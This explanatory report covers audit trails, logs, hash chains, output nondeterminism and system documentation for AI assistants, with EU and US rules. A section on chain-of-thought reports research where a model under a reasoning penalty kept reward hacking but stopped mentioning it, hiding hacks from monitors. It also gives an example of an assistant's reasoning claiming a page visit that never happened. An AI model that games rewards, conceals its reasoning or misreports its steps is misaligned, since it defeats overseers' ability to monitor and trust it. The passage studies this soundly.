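| 09:12:06 | *Tool call:* query 20416, in full. Result: 40,000 orders, 3,200 with a return. Rejected by the software because test orders were still in the data. |
| 09:12:09 | *Tool call:* query 20417, in full. Result: 39,000 orders, 3,200 with a return. Accepted. |
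| 09:12:11 | *Output:* the sentence, the figure of 8.2% and its label |
| 09:40:25 | *Human edit:* an analyst replaced "last quarter" with "July to September 2026". Both wordings kept. |
| 10:05:10 | *Approval:* the head of finance reporting approved the edited sentence for a board paper |

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At 0, the software always picks the token to which the model assigns the highest probability.

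Some of these details are easy to leave out. Prompt version 14 is a template into which the software inserts the day's date, and the meaning of "last quarter" depends on the date inserted, so the record needs that date as well as the version number. A product name alone doesn't identify the model, because a vendor can update the model and keep the name. The record should include the rejected query because it shows that the assistant nearly reported 8.0%. If many first attempts fail in the same way, someone should fix the instructions. The record should also keep both the model's wording and the analyst's, so that people can later tell them apart.

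The request field might settle the director's case. If the previous message was "How are online sales doing?", the assistant probably took the next question to be about online orders too.

Software should record each step as it happens. If it writes the whole record at the end, a run that crashes halfway leaves no record, and crashed runs are often the ones people want to investigate. The retailer can test its records by giving one to an analyst from another team and asking them to explain the answer. If the analyst has to ask a colleague for information, the record is missing a field.

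### The audit trail around it

This record starts when the manager sends her question, but much of what shaped her answer happened earlier. Someone chose the model, wrote version 14 of the prompt and connected the assistant to one returns table and not another. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single log for this wider history, from the choice of data and model through to incidents after launch. It records four groups of events:

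- *development*, such as the start of fine-tuning (further training on an organisation's own examples), an evaluation, or a new dataset version;
- *deployment*, such as a launch, an extension to more users, or a change to prompts or settings;
- *operation*, such as a request, a response, a blocked answer, or the opening of an incident;
- *decisions*, which are approvals, waivers of a normal control, and attestations, for example that the company has a licence for its data.

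The design has three layers. In the *capture* layer, small pieces of code attached to existing tools send an entry whenever something happens. People enter their decisions through a form with fields for who is deciding, why, what the decision covers and its conditions. The *store* layer keeps the entries in time order and allows only additions. The *use* layer lets an auditor check that the log is intact, retrieve everything about one model or deployment, compare two versions, and export part of the log as evidence.

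Every entry has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment involved, and the details. Two more fields protect the log against changes, and a digital signature is optional. The shared identifiers let an auditor connect an evaluation in March with a launch in April and a complaint in June.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need with an invented bank whose assistant answers questions about mortgages. Months after launch, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later called unsuitable. The bank has to establish which fine-tuned model was live when the assistant gave that advice, with which prompts and settings, and who had approved them. At many organisations, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and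 emails. With an audit trail, the bank could look them up. It would still have to work out why this customer got bad advice, because the trail gives the order of events, and a change that came before the complaint did not necessarily cause the problem.

Approvals belong in the same log as technical events because reviewers often need to check whether the two match. Suppose the retailer's log of software changes shows that prompt version 14 went live on 3 November, and an email from the head of finance reporting says "fine by me" on 5 November. She may have approved version 14 two days late or version 15 in advance. Logging her approval with the version and deployment it covers would make this clear, and would let software enforce the order of approval and deployment. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a stricter version of the format for high-risk systems could require an approval before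 any launch.

They also built a small open-source version, which shows such a log is feasible. They did not measure the overhead of running it or try it with auditors, and they call for studies of how auditors and regulators use these logs.

For each request, the open-source version of their trail stores fingerprints of the question and response, the time taken and, if the operator wishes, a short preview. The full text stays in other logs with tighter access, so the trail alone would not explain the manager's answer. The retailer therefore needs both a detailed record of each run and a trail that holds the run's fingerprint and links it to the versions and approvals in force at the time.

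### A hash chain with three entries

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the log since. Ojewale and colleagues protect theirs with a *hash chain*. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. Each entry stores a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

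*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Here *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n*, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Their software uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, and starts the chain from the fixed word "GENESIS".

SHA-256 is too long to work through by hand, but a toy function shows the idea. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The starting fingerprint is 111.

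| Entry | Contents | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,000 orders | 7 × 111 + 39,000 = 39,777 | 777 |
| 2 | 3,200 orders with a return | 7 × 777 + 3,200 = 8,639 | 639 |
| 3 | Return rate of 8.2%, stored as 82 | 7 × 639 + 82 = 4,555 | 555 |

Suppose someone who wants a lower return rate changes entry 2 from 3,200 to 2,600. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 8,039, so the fingerprint should be 039, but the entry still has 639. Each repair moves the mismatch to the next entry. If the forger replaces 639 with 039, entry 3 no longer fits, because 7 × 39 + 82 is 355 and its recorded fingerprint is 555.

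The forger can remove it by recalculating all the later entries. In this chain that means changing entry 3 to 6.7% and its fingerprint to 340, after which the auditor will find nothing wrong. A computer can do this quickly even for a very long log. The chain therefore reveals tampering by someone who can alter only a few entries, but not by an operator who controls the whole file. This matters most when the operator is a party to the dispute, as the Post Office was in the Horizon cases.

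The remedy is to keep copies of the fingerprints where the operator cannot change them. Each evening, the retailer could send the latest fingerprint to its auditor or to a timestamping service. The recipient needs only that fingerprint, 555, which depends on every entry before it and reveals nothing useful about sales. If the retailer later produces a chain that ends in 340 for that evening, the auditor knows that someone has rewritten it.

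Lodged copies also expose a simpler kind of tampering, which is deleting entries from the end of the log. Replaying the chain doesn't detect this, although Ojewale and colleagues say it confirms that nobody has truncated the log. If the retailer deletes entry 3, the first two entries still replay perfectly, and only someone who knows that the chain once reached 555 will notice.

The operator can still rewrite the day's entries until the evening copy goes out, so the interval between copies should depend on how much could go wrong in a day. A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything.

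The toy function is too weak for real use because changing 3,200 to 4,200 would leave the fingerprint at 639. Finding a change that leaves a SHA-256 fingerprint the same would take far more computing power than anyone has.

### Reconstructing an answer and repeating it

With a good record, the retailer can reconstruct the manager's answer without running the assistant again. Repeating the answer means sending the same request and seeing whether the same output comes back. A failed repetition does not necessarily mean the record is wrong, because an accurate record can describe an output that the system would not produce again.

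Some parts of the run should be reproducible. Running query 20417 on the stored snapshot will always give 39,000 orders and 3,200 returns. The model's choice of query is less predictable. At a temperature above 0, the model picks each token partly by chance, and hosted models often give varying answers even at 0.

The cause is rounding. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

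*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces the variation to the way servers group requests from several users and process them together. The size of the group affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so the manager's answer can depend on how busy the service was at 09:12. The resulting difference in the sums is usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

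Researchers asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the order of operations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

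Making the output repeatable slowed the model. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, another program for running models, soon reported an average slowdown of about 34% for their own version. The method fixes the output only while the model, software and hardware stay the same, and a company that rents a model cannot install it on the vendor's servers. It also doesn't make answers more accurate, so an assistant that picks the wrong returns table will pick it again whenever the same request is repeated.

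Assistants that search the web vary much more, because the search can return different pages. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent 200 queries on each of three subjects (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) to three services on nine consecutive days. Sielinski then compared the websites cited in each pair of answers to the same query, measuring overlap as the number both answers cited divided by the number either cited. If one answer cites sites A, B, C and D and the other cites C, D, E and F, they share two of six, an overlap of 0.33.

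| Service | Median overlap | Pairs with identical websites | Pairs with none in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.29–0.31 | 0.01–0.10% | 0.4–1.6% |
| SearchGPT | 0.33–0.40 | 5.3–8.0% | 6.1–8.9% |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 3.3–4.7% | 1.1–2.4% |

The ranges cover the three subjects. Changes to the cited pages explain little of the variation in citations. Sielinski, who works at the company IQRush, compared SHA-256 hashes of the pages' text and found that most pages had stayed the same. Citations also shifted when Sielinski repeated the running-gear queries every ten minutes for about four hours.

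Many reasonable sources cover which bird feeder to buy, so these figures probably overstate the variation for a question such as how long Northgate gives customers to return clothes. But the study also counted two different pages on one website as a match, which hides some variation. Different sources may also support the same answer. Still, asking again to recover a missing source will often return a different set, so the record should hold the passages the assistant retrieved, their addresses, and the time it retrieved them.

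Repeating a request can still show how often something happens. Suppose the November and December records match in every field up to the first query, but one of the two queries leaves out the shops. The retailer can send the same request 20 times and count how many queries leave them out. If four do, chance is a good explanation. If none do, chance becomes less likely, but a mistake that occurs one time in ten would be absent from all 20 runs about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

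### Why a model's reasoning is not a record

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model generates this text in the same way as the answer, so a company can't rely on it as a record of how the answer was produced, even though it reads like one. The log entry for a tool call is more reliable because it comes from the software that made the call. For example, if the assistant's reasoning includes "Northgate's returns page confirms 60 days" but the log shows one search and no page visit, the assistant never opened the page.

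Written reasoning can still be informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, argues that people can check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, although they will miss some misbehaviour. OpenAI finds that models' reasoning is generally easy to interpret and monitor today, but warns that this may change.

Training could change a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

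During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only those words would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, so they do not combine exactly. As a rough illustration, suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 unmentioned. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

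This was one small run that did not feed into any product, and Google inferred hacking from features of the solutions. Still, there is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in its reasoning, because mentions stayed about as frequent throughout a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

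The damage may not occur every time. OpenAI also graded written reasoning by accident and presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises more concern about similar accidents at Anthropic, arguing that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake, and that later models might also reason misleadingly if they learn from earlier models' reasoning.

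Even without such accidents, a model's written reasoning can become less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes. One is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding only the answer can also change the written reasoning.

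A customer usually can't tell which of these things happened while a vendor was training its model. Some vendors supply only a summary of the reasoning, which is one more step away from what the model did. The retailer can keep the text, marked as written by the model, and use it to find things to check. If the reasoning includes a doubt about exchanges, an analyst knows where to look, but still has to check the query and the orders to settle the question.

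### Privacy and deletion

A record detailed enough to reconstruct an answer can contain a lot of personal information. A shop assistant may paste a customer's complaint into a question, and a manager may ask about an employee's sick leave. The questions also reveal what staff don't know. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal content as possible, removing sensitive details and logging who reads the logs. They also warn against using the logs as an excuse to monitor workers.

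They prefer metadata to raw text, which protects privacy but makes reconstruction harder. No one can work out why an answer was wrong from only its fingerprint, time and length. The retailer can limit this conflict between privacy and reconstruction by keeping the full text in a restricted store and only its fingerprint in the chain. If a customer has a right to erasure, the retailer deletes the text, and the chain still replays correctly because the fingerprint remains.

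However, a fingerprint of short, predictable text offers little protection. Anyone with a list of customer numbers can calculate each one's fingerprint and look for a match. The software should add a long random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number when it deletes the text.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU AI Act requires logging for *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes software for choosing among job applicants. A sales assistant that only reports return rates would normally fall outside this category.

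- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and allow the provider and the user organisation to monitor how it works.
- **Article 19** requires *providers*, who develop the system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, to keep these logs.
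- **Article 26** requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, to keep them as well.

Both keep only the logs under their control, for a period of at least six months that suits the system's purpose, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Article 12 leaves most of what logs must contain unspecified. It sets minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not specifically require prompt versions, approvals or hash chains. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to explain a particular answer.

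Six months is also short for many disputes. The bank's customer in Ojewale and colleagues' example complained months after the launch, and the courts did not establish until 2019 that Horizon had produced false shortfalls years earlier. It makes more sense to keep a record for as long as someone can challenge the decision based on it. In England, for instance, a person generally has six years to sue over a broken contract. The retailer might delete most questions about return rates after six months but keep the record behind a figure in its annual accounts for as long as the accounts themselves.

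### What the records cost

Text takes little space to store. If the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day and each record takes 200 kilobytes, a year's records come to 73 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Snapshots of the database can take far more space. At 50 gigabytes a night, a year of full copies would take about 18 terabytes. The retailer can avoid most of that by storing only what changed each day, or by keeping only the rows used to produce figures that somebody approved for use.

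Staff time is probably the larger expense, because someone has to connect every tool to the log, handle deletion requests and find the relevant entries when something goes wrong. Ojewale and colleagues point out that a busy system can produce millions of records, so auditors need software that summarises them and flags anomalies. When an assistant combines several models and search tools, their entries need common identifiers and timestamps from synchronised clocks so that someone unfamiliar with the system can put them in order.

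### Gaps between suppliers

The retailer can record what it sends to the vendor and what comes back, but not what happens in between. The vendor may have added its own instructions, sent the question to a smaller model at a busy time, or run a search and passed on only the results. The Act's phrase "under their control" allows the same gap, because a deployer whose software runs entirely on a provider's servers may hold no logs at all. The provider may also rent its model from another company.

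Ojewale and colleagues propose *signed pointers* for this situation. With each answer, the vendor would send a digitally signed reference to the matching entry in its log, along with a few non-secret fields, such as the exact model version and fingerprints of the files involved. The retailer would store the reference. In a dispute, an auditor with access to the vendor's log could find the entry and confirm that it is the one the vendor referred to at the time. The vendor would not have to show its log to every customer.

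A pointer to a log entry is useless once the vendor has deleted the entry. The retailer's contract should specify how long the vendor will keep the logs, who may inspect them and how quickly. It should also require the vendor to report the exact model version with every answer. A small customer may not be able to get those terms, but it can still keep its own record of the exchange and choose a vendor that offers dated model versions over one that changes its model without notice.

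## Documenting the system as a whole

Users need a description of the whole system. The record of the manager's answer shows how the assistant arrived at 8.2%, but not how often the assistant gets such questions wrong, whether the retailer meant staff to use it for board papers, or who will fix a mistake. Users can't work these things out from the answer either, because a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one.

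*System documentation* means documents that describe a model or product as a whole, such as model cards, system cards and instructions for use. The retailer's page for staff might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use it for | Questions about past orders, sales and returns, for use inside the company |
| Do not use it for | Forecasts; questions about individual customers or employees; published figures, unless an analyst has checked them |
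| Known failures | Sometimes counts exchanges as returns |
| Test results | Returns: 35 of 50 questions right (70%). Everything else: 945 of 950 right (99.5%). Graded on 6 November 2026. |
| Data | Sales database, copied every night; orders since January 2022; no sales through other companies' websites |
| Version | Assistant 2.3, with prompt version 14, in use since 3 November 2026 |
| Report an error to | The reporting desk, which replies within one working day and adds confirmed faults to this page |

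The manager can use the test results to estimate the chance of a wrong answer, which is *q* in the earlier formula for when checking pays. Suppose £500 is at stake and a check catches nine errors in ten. Checking an answer about returns is worth up to 0.30 × 0.9 × £500, or £135, while checking any other answer is worth about £2.40. If an analyst's check costs £40, the manager should pay for checks only on answers about returns. If she knew only the overall error rate of 2%, she would value every check at £9 and never check a returns figure. An estimate from fifty questions is rough, but even if the true error rate for returns were 17%, the check would still be worth about £77.

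### Rewriting a vague limitation

Many products come with a warning like this one:

> The assistant may occasionally produce inaccurate results. Please verify important information.

This is true of every AI system. It also applies equally to every answer, so it gives the manager no reason to check one answer rather than another. Suppose all 15 wrong answers about returns came from the warehouse's table, which includes exchanges. The warning could then read:

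> When you ask about returns, the assistant sometimes counts exchanges too, which makes the figure too high. This happened in 15 of 50 test questions. The label under the figure includes the table name. If it is `returns_v3`, the figure leaves exchanges out. Figures from any other table should not be used and should go to the reporting desk.

Staff can follow this without knowing SQL. It takes more work to write because someone has to sort the errors by cause, and it will be wrong as soon as someone fixes the tables. The vague version may appeal to people partly because it never goes out of date.

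When a failure leaves no visible sign in the answer, the documented limitation has to describe the questions that trigger it, for example "Do not ask about orders that customers paid for with gift cards." Listing what nobody has tested also helps. If all 1,000 test questions were in English, staff who ask in Polish should know that.

### From datasheets to system cards

The main formats date from 2018 and 2019. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in March 2018, borrowed an idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform and under what conditions. The paper lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer, including why they collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned it, which uses they advise against and who maintains it. The answers were mainly for people deciding whether to train or test a model on the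 data.

In August 2018, researchers at IBM proposed *FactSheets* for AI services. They based them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet covers the service a customer buys, which may contain several models, and describes the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented in January 2019, proposed a short document for each trained model. The document lists intended and out-of-scope uses and breaks down test results by group, such as age or sex, and by condition. One of the paper's examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs. Such a model could perform well on average but still have a high error rate for older men.

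Model cards suited models with one task. A large language model has too many uses to list briefly, and its behaviour also depends on the instructions, filters and tools around it, so developers began to publish longer *system cards*, such as the one OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023. These focus on tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and some run to more than a hundred pages. They are probably more useful to safety researchers and policymakers than to someone who wants to know whether to believe a return rate.

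The name can also mislead a buyer. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded University of California, Berkeley playbook for managers, defines a system as the full application built on a model, including its prompts, interface, data and safeguards. One model can power many systems. By that definition, no vendor's card can fully describe the retailer's assistant, because the vendor doesn't know that the retailer has two returns tables. The retailer has to document its own part and link to the vendor's card for the rest.

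### A procedure for writing the documents

Smith and Luka compare AI documentation to a building's, where occupants need exit signs, operators need blueprints and inspectors need compliance reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, also start from the reader's decision, borrowing the idea of *materiality* from financial reporting. Information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. One author works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and the other has it as a client, but the test is useful despite these ties.

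**Name the readers and their decisions.** For the retailer's assistant, the list might be:

| Reader | Decision | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who ask questions | Whether to use an answer, check it or ask a person | One page, linked from every answer |
| Head of finance reporting | Whether to allow a new use | Two or three pages on test results, the cost of errors and who is responsible |
| Analysts who maintain it | Where a fault comes from and what to change | Technical notes on tables, prompts, test questions and past faults |
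| Auditor | Whether the system meets a stated standard | The full file, with approvals and evidence |

The documentation should have a separate layer for each kind of reader. To apply the materiality test, the writer can delete a sentence and ask whether that reader might now decide differently. If not, the sentence can be left out. The page for staff would therefore omit a description of the model's architecture. Facts that appear in several layers should come from one stored copy, as glossary definitions do.

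The document should tie every claim to evidence. For "99.5% right", the evidence is the graded questions, along with the labels that any test score needs. For "the assistant cannot open employees' records", it is the database's dated list of permissions. A claim such as "the vendor does not train its models on our questions" may be supported only by a contract clause, in which case the document should mark it as a promise rather than an observation. If a claim has no evidence, the writer should remove it or add "not tested".

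**Set the events that force an update.** The retailer might choose these:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, or someone changes the prompt | Rerun the test and update the results and version |
| A table, data source or glossary entry changes | Retest the questions that depend on it and review the known failures |
| A new department or a new use | Review permitted uses and add test questions of the new kind |
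| A confirmed error of a kind not yet listed | Add it to the known failures the same day |
| Six months without any of these | Review the whole page |

It isn't always obvious when a change is large enough to matter. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians consider it a different one and want a full reassessment.

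According to Ferrario, a system remains the same only while it keeps its function, its commitments (on accuracy, fairness, explanations and so on) and the level at which it meets them. The triage system would then count as new, unless the provider had planned for these changes in advance. Taken literally, this is too strict for everyday documentation, because almost any retraining shifts accuracy a little. But applying it does require someone to write down the commitments, and Ferrario recommends stating a system's purpose in more precise, testable terms. For example, "answers at least 95% of each type of question about past orders correctly" can be tested, while "supports better decisions" is too vague. The retailer's assistant fails the 95% test, so the retailer would have to take returns off the list of permitted uses until someone fixes the tables.

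### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act makes much of this compulsory. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design such systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system must also come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They have to cover at least:

- who the provider is and how to contact it;
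- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect, how the provider tested them, and what could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where relevant, how well it works for particular groups of people, what input data it needs, and how to explain and interpret its output;
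- changes that the provider planned at the time of the first conformity assessment;
- measures for human oversight;
- the hardware it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

When an employer buys software that scores job applicants, the instructions Article 13 requires are for the employer. The article does not entitle a rejected applicant to see them or require the provider to publish them. Making the instructions concise can also conflict with making them complete, which is another reason to write them in layers.

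The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The logging duties for high-risk systems follow the same timetable.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing among job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
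| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market or in service before the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy applicant-scoring software in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 13 applying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. That gives providers a reason to describe their changes as small. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The amendments also simplify documentation duties for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

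Article 13 specifies what the instructions must cover, but provides no common format. ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard from 2025, helps by providing a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system, arranged by level: the context of use, the system, its models and its datasets. It defines each item and relates it to the needs of different readers, so two suppliers who follow it should mean the same thing by the same heading. It works best as a checklist. Citing the standard shows how a vendor arranges its information, but does not guarantee that the information is true or detailed enough for a particular buyer.

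### How much developers disclose

The latest broad measurement of transparency is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025). It scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A developer could earn one point on each of 100 indicators, of which 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects.

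The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. For six others, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, and the average score rose by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs came next, and a middle group of seven, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies disclosed least about the resources behind their models, averaging 9.2 out of 34 points.

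Some of the indicators matter directly to a buyer:

| Information | Companies that disclosed enough (of 13) |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks the developer considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

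Nearly every company published test scores, but none gave outsiders enough information to judge how many of the test answers were in its model's training data.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not really comparable because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, several became stricter, and four of the companies were new. Wan and colleagues conclude that progress has reversed, and individual cases are better evidence of decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

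A score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise. A developer can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. That may be how Writer scored 100% on usage data even though no company gave detailed figures on how much people use its model.

The AI agent's results suggest that buyers may also struggle to find information developers have already disclosed. For the six companies without reports, the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and it missed material the humans had found on eight. A buyer with only a few hours to search will overlook more than these specialists did. Collecting the information in one place would therefore help even if the developer disclosed nothing new.

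### Outdated and one-sided documents

Critics object that a system card describes the system only as it was on the day of its release. The usual reply is to give each edition a number and date, as for glossary entries. Every developer in the Index published a change log, but at least six, including Amazon and Meta, did not disclose how they version and retire their models. Customers may therefore struggle to tell which edition describes the model they use.

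Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend reporting on a regular, predictable schedule. That suits investors, but a prompt can change every week. The retailer could have its software block any new version of the assistant until somebody has confirmed or revised the page for staff. The software could also link each answer to the page that was current at the time. Software can also fill in version numbers and test scores. Versioning cannot help with failures nobody has found yet, so users need a way to report them.

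The people who write these documents also have an interest in what readers conclude. The pattern in the Index fits this, since good capability results help sell a model, while Wan and colleagues point out that publishing risks may make lawsuits more likely. The main remedy is outside checks, such as the Index and Free Systems' *Model Cards*. *Model Cards* turns AI companies' model cards into trading cards that people can compare, which makes gaps in the reporting easier to see.

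Both projects examine what a company has disclosed. Neither reruns the company's tests, so a false but detailed claim could still earn credit. A buyer can try to reproduce a few of the claims that matter. Fifty questions from the retailer's own staff would have exposed the trouble with returns, which no vendor could have described in its card.

### Unread documents and the US health rule

Smith and Luka's group surveyed 400 end users, developers and policymakers in 2026. Only 32% of the end users had ever accessed a model card, and some of those may not have read much of it. End users prioritized citations, privacy information and signs of how confident the system is. Developers and policymakers cared more about training data and independent audits.

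A similar doubt helped end a US documentation rule. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 *source attributes*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. The description also had to be in plain language and available on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

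In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the agency responsible for the requirement, proposed to drop it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

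The agency issued its final rule in October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that it was much less sweeping than the proposal. The rule still eliminates the source attributes, which the agency calls AI "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the changes take effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and a few on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). After that, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it, preferably before signing a contract.

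The requirement had applied for only about a year when the agency proposed to remove it, which is little time to find out whether the documents do any good. Clinical benefit is also a narrow test. A hospital choosing between two sepsis alerts could use each developer's description of the patients it tested its alert on, even if no doctor ever opened it. Likewise, the 32% in the survey is evidence against model cards as a way of informing end users, but not against their use by a purchasing team.

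A better design for end users is to show the one fact they need where they make the decision. The retailer's assistant could print "Returns questions: 70% right in the last test" beside every figure about returns, and only there. The manager would then see the most important line of the documentation without searching for it.

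## Checking one answer and auditing many

Suppose the manager is about to use the 8.2% return rate in a decision that would cost the retailer €2,000 if the figure were wrong. An analyst whose time costs €60 an hour could reconstruct the figure from the sales database, but without a label or a stored query, this would take about two hours.

If 5% of such answers are wrong and the analyst catches 90% of errors, the earlier formula values a check at 5% × 90% × €2,000, or €90. The reconstruction costs €120, so the manager should skip it. With a good calculation label, the analyst can confirm the figure in ten minutes for €10, well below the check's €90 value. At these rates, a reconstruction is worth its cost only when more than about €2,670 is at stake, while the ten-minute check is worth it above about €220.

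A quick check may miss more errors than a slow one, but it can still be better value. If it caught only 60% of errors, it would be worth €60, six times its cost. The quick check also helps show when the slow one is worth doing. If half the answers that fail the quick check are wrong, reconstructing one of them is worth 50% × 90% × €2,000, or €900.

### Explanations that shorten the check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that a way through exists, the person has to solve the maze or trust the system. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. Computer scientists call such an aid a *certificate*, which makes a solution quick to check even if it was slow to find. For example,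 the factors 89 and 97 let a person quickly confirm that 8,633 is not prime.

Even a poor system can help a little when its answers are this easy to check. Suppose it is right only 10% of the time, but users can always tell whether an answer is right. Someone who gets 80% right alone can accept the system's correct answers and work out the rest, getting 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right in total.

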